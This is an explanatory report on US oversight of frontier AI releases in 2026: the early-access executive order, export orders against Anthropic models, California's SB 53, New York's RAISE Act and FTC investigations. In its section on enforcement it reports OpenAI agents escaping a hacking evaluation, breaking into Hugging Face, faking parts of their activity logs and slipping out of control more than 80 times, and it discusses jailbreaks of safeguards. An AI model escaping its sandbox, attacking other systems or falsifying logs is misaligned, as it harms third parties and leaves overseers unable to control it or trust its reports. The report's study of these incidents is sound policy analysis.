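# Government pre-release review and reporting duties for US frontier AI developers

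## What reporting, access, review and approval mean for an AI release

In pre-release review, public officials examine a powerful AI model before its developer offers it to the public. In the United States, this practice rests mostly on voluntary agreements and, since June 2026, on an executive order. Some federal and state laws also require developers to file reports and hand over records. No general federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Federal officials have still kept models from the public, and journalists and lawyers have called this review, clearance, approval or licensing, often without much distinction. These terms differ in who makes the decision and what happens if the developer refuses, which are the two points that matter to a developer.

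### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are two of the leading US developers. "Most capable" is too vague for a law, so laws usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The common figure is 10^26. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities, such as finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, pass a classified threshold. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the order has no public definition of the term. A developer therefore has to ask whether its model is covered, because it can't tell from the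 published text.

A model's weights are the numbers it ends up with after training. Together with its architecture, they are the entire working model, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and anyone with a copy can run it. Some developers publish their weights for download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell API access, which lets users send prompts and receive answers over the internet without seeing the weights or the source code. This choice determines how much a government can do after a release, because a developer can switch off an API but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. For example, the Commerce Department's testing centre has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, but it could not have recalled the weights whatever it found.

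Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Some jailbreaks extract only a little help in particular circumstances, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards of its Fable 5 model without finding a universal jailbreak, and that someone would probably find one eventually. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If so, pre-release test results on how well a model's safeguards hold will go out of date much sooner than results on what the model can do, which are fairly lasting.

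In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small vetted group before everyone else. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which by the company's count had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14409 calls such early recipients "trusted partners" and provides for the government to help choose them. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model before releasing it. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this use, however extensive it is.

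### Six things a government can do about a release

The lightest form of government involvement is receiving a report. The developer sends officials a document about the model, its tests or something that went wrong, and still makes every decision about the release. If a statute requires the report, a developer that fails to file it faces whatever penalty the statute provides, but can usually keep selling the model.

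Access goes further, because officials use the model itself. The executive order provides for up to 30 days of access before the planned release to trusted partners, rather than before the public release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, stresses that developers who take part keep control of when they release. Developers can legally refuse, but it is less clear whether refusing has other consequences. The order does not address this, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), so agencies have room to create incentives. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents.

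Officials with access can also test the model and give an opinion on it, which may be unfavourable. The opinion has no legal effect. A developer can refuse the test or ignore the result, and a favourable result does not bind the government either. Anthropic worked with US officials on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the Commerce Department still acted against the model.

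The government can also ask the developer to delay or limit the release. In June 2026, two White House offices made the first such request before a launch, asking OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The developer can legally refuse. But both sides know that the officials who ask may work alongside others who hold power over the company.

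Under a licence requirement, the developer may not go ahead until an agency approves, so official silence or delay keeps the model off the market, and going ahead without the licence is itself a violation. A licence requirement that covers release in general is called preclearance. The United States has no preclearance rule for AI models. It does have export licences, which concern only foreign recipients, including some inside the country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which export law calls a deemed export.

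The last step is an order to withdraw a model after release. Officials make the decision, and a developer who keeps the model running breaks the law. The only large example so far, the order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was formally an export licence requirement. It became a withdrawal because Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at short notice and disabled both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An export licence for a service that anyone can reach online is therefore closer to a general release licence than its legal description suggests.

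The ranking compares how strongly each power constrains one developer in one case. Across a whole industry, a licence rule would have more effect than the power to withdraw, because every model would need a licence, whereas officials have to single out a model before they can withdraw it.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer called Calder thinks its new model may be a covered frontier model. It asks the government, which confirms that it is, and Calder gives the agencies 30 days of access. On day 25 the testers report that the model can break into hospital software, and they advise against release. Calder disagrees, sends the model to its trusted partners on day 31, and releases it to the public a week later.

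Calder has done nothing unlawful. The government had access and gave an opinion, which can fairly be called a review but not an approval. Calder could still face government action, though. Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Officials therefore cannot derive such a power from the early-access framework, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could write to Calder on day 32 if it had the statutory grounds.

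In a second example, a White House official telephones another developer, Marlow, a week before launch and asks for a three-week delay. The official cites no statute and sends no letter. Marlow waits three weeks and then launches.

Legally, the developer made the decision, as in Calder's case. It is harder to be sure who decided in practice. Marlow may have agreed with the official, wanted time for its own repairs, or feared the consequences of refusing, and an outsider could not tell which. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limited launch of GPT-5.6 as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position under a binding order. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) treats the federal arrangement as effectively a licensing system. That view has some merit, because if every developer always waits when asked, models come out on the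 same schedule as they would under a licence.

The request to Marlow still differs from a licence rule in two ways. Marlow could have launched on the original date without breaking any law, while a company under a licence rule would have needed approval first. The request is also harder to challenge, because a company refused a licence can contest the agency's decision, while Marlow received only a telephone call. A case's place on the scale should depend on the legal consequences a developer would have faced for refusing, so Marlow's compliance does not turn the request into an order. How free Marlow felt to refuse is a separate question that requires evidence about the pressure.

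### What each legal instrument can bind

A statute is a law passed by Congress or a state legislature, and it can bind any developer it covers. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes using power a statute gives it, and it also binds companies as long as the agency stays within that power. The regulations that have mattered most for AI releases so far are the Export Administration Regulations, which get their authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

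An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually addressed to government officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the President's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. In the standard illustration, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that President Truman had exceeded his authority by seizing the country's steel mills (Constitutional Law Reporter, *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*). In practice, an executive order binds a private AI company only where a statute supplies the power. Executive Order 14409 instructs agencies to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" share their models, and does not try to bind the developers themselves.

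Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

An agreement binds only those who sign it, and only to what they promised. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service observed that such agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

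The remaining instrument is the "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send under the export regulations to tell a named firm, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department does not have to write a general rule first. The official in charge of export controls told S&P Global that it also does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. The letter is therefore the fastest compulsory tool in the set, but it cannot go beyond the statute and regulation behind it. Whether those cover API access is in dispute. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), called the legal authority for the June letter plausible. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), pointed to three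 official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that support the older view that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

### The agencies

CAISI is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, housed in NIST. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The centre's name on its official page is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, or CAISSI, though the older abbreviation is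 still more familiar.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls and issues "is-informed" letters. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, and its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the cyber defence of civilian federal systems. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office central to the 2026 review arrangements and one of the two offices that approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse, set out in Executive Order 14409, that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

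These bodies are not entirely separate. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
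| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds it | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Nextgov |
| April 2026 | Anthropic previews Claude Mythos Preview | SiliconANGLE |
| 21 May 2026 | The White House pulls a draft order with a 90-day access period | Arnold & Porter |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a period of up to 30 days | Federal Register |
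| 12 June 2026 | Commerce imposes an export licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mayer Brown |
| 25 June 2026 | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Axios |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce ends the licence requirement for both Anthropic models | Cybersecurity News |
| 1 August 2026 | Agencies meet the deadline for the early-access framework, which stays unpublished | Constantin |
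| 29 September 2026 | President Trump signs the "Super Intelligence" renaming order | Compton |
| 8 November 2026 | The Associated Press reports that CAISI staff are reporting to the White House | PBS News |

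## Duties to report on models to federal and state authorities

President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed a federal reporting duty on frontier developers, which the government dropped in January 2025. California has had its own reporting duty since 1 January 2026, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. Both state laws use the compute threshold from Biden's order, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it.

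### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

The federal duty came from section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies had to report if they were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards, such as training to refuse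 dangerous requests, still met the definition.

It is hard to know whether a half-trained model fits a description like that, so the order added computing thresholds that applied until Commerce set its own. A company had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as genomes.

Companies had to report on a continuing basis on their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how they secured them. In addition, they had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done to fix the problems. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological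 weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence events, and self-replication.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location and computing power of their clusters. The reporting threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal networking. A cluster of that size needs about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full capacity, or 29 days at 40% of capacity. Officials would therefore have known, before any training began, where someone could train a reportable model within about a month.

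The order cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about production for national defence, as the source of its power over private companies. Section 705 lets the President demand information, reports and records to administer the Act. BIS has long used this power to survey industry, for example to find out which firms make a component and how much they could produce in a crisis. The reporting duty did not rely on the Act's better-known powers to compel supply.

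Opponents argued that section 705 authorizes only such surveys. A survey measures what an industry can supply, whereas the AI duty was continuous and required companies to disclose dangers they had found in a commercial product, which is closer to safety regulation. Opponents also argued that Congress would have said so if it had wanted the Act to cover AI oversight. Defenders replied that section 705 is broadly worded and that the Act covers critical infrastructure as well as weapons. The order's stated aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". If the armed forces and power companies are going to depend on a few models, the government has reason to ask whether those models are secure and work properly, much as it asks who can make a part for a missile.

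The reply is strong for information about clusters, training plans and the security of weights, which resembles what BIS already collects in surveys. It is weaker for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the results give little information about supply.

The Biden White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had used the Act to compel reports from developers. BIS then tried to make the duty a standing regulation. Its proposed rule of September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, would have required quarterly notifications from companies planning a training run above 10^26 operations or a large new cluster within the next six months. BIS could then have sent each company detailed questions. When President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025,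 the rule was still a proposal and no court had ruled on section 705's reach.

Section 4.2(a) no longer binds anyone. Three days after the revocation, a further order required agencies to review their actions under the Biden order and undo any that conflicted with the new policy. Section 705 is part of a statute, so a later President could direct Commerce to ask for similar reports, provided Congress keeps the Act in force. Parts of the Biden order's definitions survive in California and New York law. Both states use the figure of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and list dangers that closely follow the order's three examples.

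### California's SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was stricter than the one it has now. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A year later, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires neither.

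Legislators know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, but waiting until they know more could be dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a solution to this problem. Under the law, companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence behind them, and the government gets some means of checking their claims.

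*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law applies only to large developers, but smaller ones must still provide a basic report when they release a model, report serious incidents, and avoid making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

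"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

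A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights, among other topics. The law sets no minimum standards for these practices. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers only have to say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a company could comply fully while promising very little. Whatever it does promise becomes a legal duty, and it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise less, and the main counterweight is public criticism of weak frameworks.

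A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report gives the release date, intended uses, restrictions and similar facts. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in the system card, the long technical document that usually comes out with a model. The law sets no waiting period and does not require a state official to read the report before the model is released.

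A staged release brings the reporting deadline forward. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless that use is primarily development or evaluation. Calder, the hypothetical developer in the earlier example, gave its model to government testers for 30 days, then to trusted partners, and a week later to everyone. The government tests would not count as deployment. But if the trusted partners use the model to repair their own software, the better reading is that Calder has deployed it on day 31. Its report would then be due that day, assuming Calder is a large developer and the model is above the compute threshold. Calder could still redact material on national security or cybersecurity grounds, but it would have to explain the redactions as far as it safely could and keep the full text for five years.

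SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials can therefore learn about a risky model months before its release, though only through the company's own summary.

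The same office receives reports of "critical safety incidents", which a frontier developer must file within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
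- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has come to harm.

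The Attorney General enforces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large developers that break the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. A penalty of that size is unlikely to change the date of a major launch, although an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could harm the company more than the penalty itself.

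Supporters see the law's narrowness as its main strength. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reports leave room for experiment, unlike technical mandates or pre-deployment approval, and let the state build rules around demonstrated risks. This is persuasive if the reports reveal those risks, but the events of summer 2026 gave some reason to doubt that they do.

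### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then replaced the text before it took effect, so older summaries can mislead. For instance, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a version that required large developers to implement, document and audit safety protocols as a condition of deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment brought the law closer to California's SB 53 and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the exact start date as 1 January 2027.

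The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definitions as SB 53, including the catastrophic risk thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only hosts another developer's model, or builds an application on top of it, is not a frontier developer.

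| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Office in charge of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
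| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Report at release | Before or at deployment | Same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
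| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Filing needed to operate | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First public summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

New York's 72-hour deadline can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until its internal investigation is over to report. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the discovery happened. A developer covered by both laws will probably follow New York's deadline and send California the same facts.

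New York's new office can also write rules, so the duties may become more detailed without another vote in the legislature.

The disclosure statement comes closest to a licence. Under section 1428, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file and payment of its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and main owners, and three people whom officials can contact. It does not cover the model's safety, and the section sets no safety test that a model could fail. In practice this is a registration requirement, and a developer can satisfy it well before a launch.

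### The compute threshold in numbers

A developer can estimate whether a model's training exceeds 10^26 operations by calculating 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. For those models, the formula counts only the active parameters, and the full model can be several times larger.

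Take a model with 10^12 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25

This is 10% below the threshold, so the model is not a frontier model under either state's law. Training on 1.6 × 10^13 tokens would bring the total to 9.6 × 10^25, still below the threshold, but 1.7 × 10^13 tokens would bring it to 1.02 × 10^26, and the model would be covered. The additional trillion tokens are unlikely to make the model much more dangerous.

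Both laws add the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, to that of the original training run. If the developer of the 9 × 10^25 model spent slightly more than 10^25 further operations on reinforcement learning, the model would pass the threshold. The laws do not mention the compute used to produce training data. A small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one may gain many of the larger model's abilities, even though its own training uses well under 10^26 operations.

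The more serious weakness is that training methods improve. If a developer learns to get the same abilities from half the compute, the 1.02 × 10^26 model would take only 5.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and the law would no longer cover it even though it was no safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

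Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. But most of the duties apply to individual frontier models. For a Claude model below the threshold, SB 53 requires no transparency report at release and only "encourages" developers to file incident reports. A company may still voluntarily publish a full system card for such a model.

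Outsiders can't easily tell which models are covered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded the threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high, so the actual number may have been even lower. State officials mostly have to ask a developer whether its model is a frontier model.

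A compute threshold has the advantage that a company can work out the figure before it starts training. A capability threshold, like the classified one in Executive Order 14409, requires tests on a model that already exists. SB 53 also provides for its compute threshold becoming outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether others can verify this. The department can only recommend, so the number stays until the Legislature changes it. Lowering it would help until training methods improved enough for capable models to fall below it again. A more durable rule would cover the most capable models of every large developer regardless of compute, although companies and officials would then argue about which models those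 are.

### Filings and enforcement so far

The public can see the frameworks and transparency reports, but not the incident reports or the summaries of internal risk. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised figures on incidents in 2027. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. No penalty under the law had become public by early December 2026.

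The most detailed public accusation concerns OpenAI, which published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, as SB 53 requires. The company committed to assessing each new model for four dangers (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assigning it a risk tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of OpenAI's major releases since then (the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September) had come with tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges at least three violations. The maximum penalty for three violations is $3 million.

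OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy that it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document only explains how its practices fit particular regulations. This answer is reasonable for cyber risk, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "critical", but much less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework does not assess.

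Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on facts it has not published. If it never assigned the tiers, it probably failed to follow its own framework. If it assigned them but did not publish them, the likely breach is in its transparency reports, which must summarise the results of assessments under the framework. If the models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, there may be no violation. OpenAI's published reply did not make this last argument, but any developer whose models fall below the compute threshold could make it.

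The incident-reporting requirement had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a hacking evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require a report because nobody had died or suffered injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

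The first reason is sound for three of the four kinds of incident, but the second is doubtful. The exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. Mission Local reported, from an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like the deception the law describes. The state's conclusion is easier to defend on another ground, because a report is due only if the deception also demonstrates a materially increased risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Officials could reasonably say that a break-in at one company fell short of that. They could also have decided the other way, since hundreds of agents attacking another company without human direction is some evidence of what a worse attack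 would look like.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, but not directly under SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older provisions on its title page. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code is the state's unfair competition law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance. In the introduction, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. One allegation,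 that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, resembles a breach of SB 53. Section 17200 also covers unlawful business practices in general, so the state may be able to use it to raise breaches of other statutes.

The older laws suit this case better because they don't depend on how many operations it took to train a model or on whether 50 people came to harm. They also let the state ask a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models, which matters more to a company of that size than a $1 million penalty.

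The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office was investigating the company and had subpoenaed it. The state still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state says the company answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, the state learned most of what it knows about loss of control at OpenAI from an investigation that followed a public scandal, and very little from the reporting duty it had created for that purpose.

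### The federal effort against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they burden interstate commerce. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most onerous, and used federal broadband money to put pressure on states. The provision most relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

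The order did not cancel any state law. A President can't repeal a state statute, and JD Supra's analysis noted that any challenge would need further agency action or a court case. It advised companies to treat both states' requirements as fully operative. An agency can override state law only if Congress has given it the power to do so, and it is doubtful that a communications regulator has that power over AI models. Congress could override the state laws itself, and several federal bills contain clauses that would do so. The Justice Department could also argue that compulsory reports violate developers' freedom of speech.

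Nearly a year later, the order had not stopped the states. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues treated SB 53 as a law in effect whose details California still had to settle, such as which companies it should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They wrote that it had already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Each state also lets its office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting rules at least as strict as the state's. A developer that follows the designated federal rules would then satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty, though in New York it would still have to send the state a copy of each report.

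## Federal powers to demand company records and users' data

Under the state laws, a developer describes its risks in its own words. Federal agencies can demand the underlying records and sometimes users' conversations with a model. They do so under laws that Congress passed between 1914 and 2022, none of which it wrote for AI.

Officials can usually demand a company's own records, such as emails, test results and experiment logs, without asking a judge first. Customers' data includes account details, the prompts people type and the outputs a model returns. Investigators usually need a warrant for the prompts and outputs, except in foreign intelligence work.

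### Civil investigative demands from the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive business practices. In consumer protection cases, it can use a civil investigative demand to require documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone likely to have relevant information. Journalists usually call this a subpoena, though the FTC also issues ordinary subpoenas, mainly in competition cases.

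One commissioner signs each demand under an FTC resolution, and no judge approves it. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Courts usually enforce it, because since the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* they have asked little more than whether the agency has authority, whether the demand is clear enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant. The company is generally free to tell its users, investors and the press about the demand.

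The federal government can demand an AI developer's internal safety reports and the full logs of its own tests. Customers' conversations are harder to get this way because the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may give the government.

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The news came out on 30 September, when *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards,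 marketing materials, and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to other AI organisations later.

The legal case in an FTC safety investigation depends on the company's marketing materials, because the FTC has no general power to judge whether a model is safe. It can act against a company for deception if the company told customers its product was safe while its own records showed otherwise. It can also act against practices that cause substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. The incidents of 2026 seem to fit deception better, because the organisations whose systems the models broke into were mostly not customers of the product that harmed them.

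Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC". Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its stock market flotation. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

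Anthropic was describing a possible outcome, and the FTC had not publicly ordered any such change by early December. The investigation could still affect releases before it ends, because executives who expect to defend a model's safeguards under oath have a reason to strengthen them or delay the release, even if no one tells them to.

### Warrants and orders for users' data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how federal, state and local investigators get customer data from communications and computing companies. What they need depends on what they want:

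- A subpoena, which requires no judge, gets basic account details such as a user's name, address, means of payment, session times and internet address.
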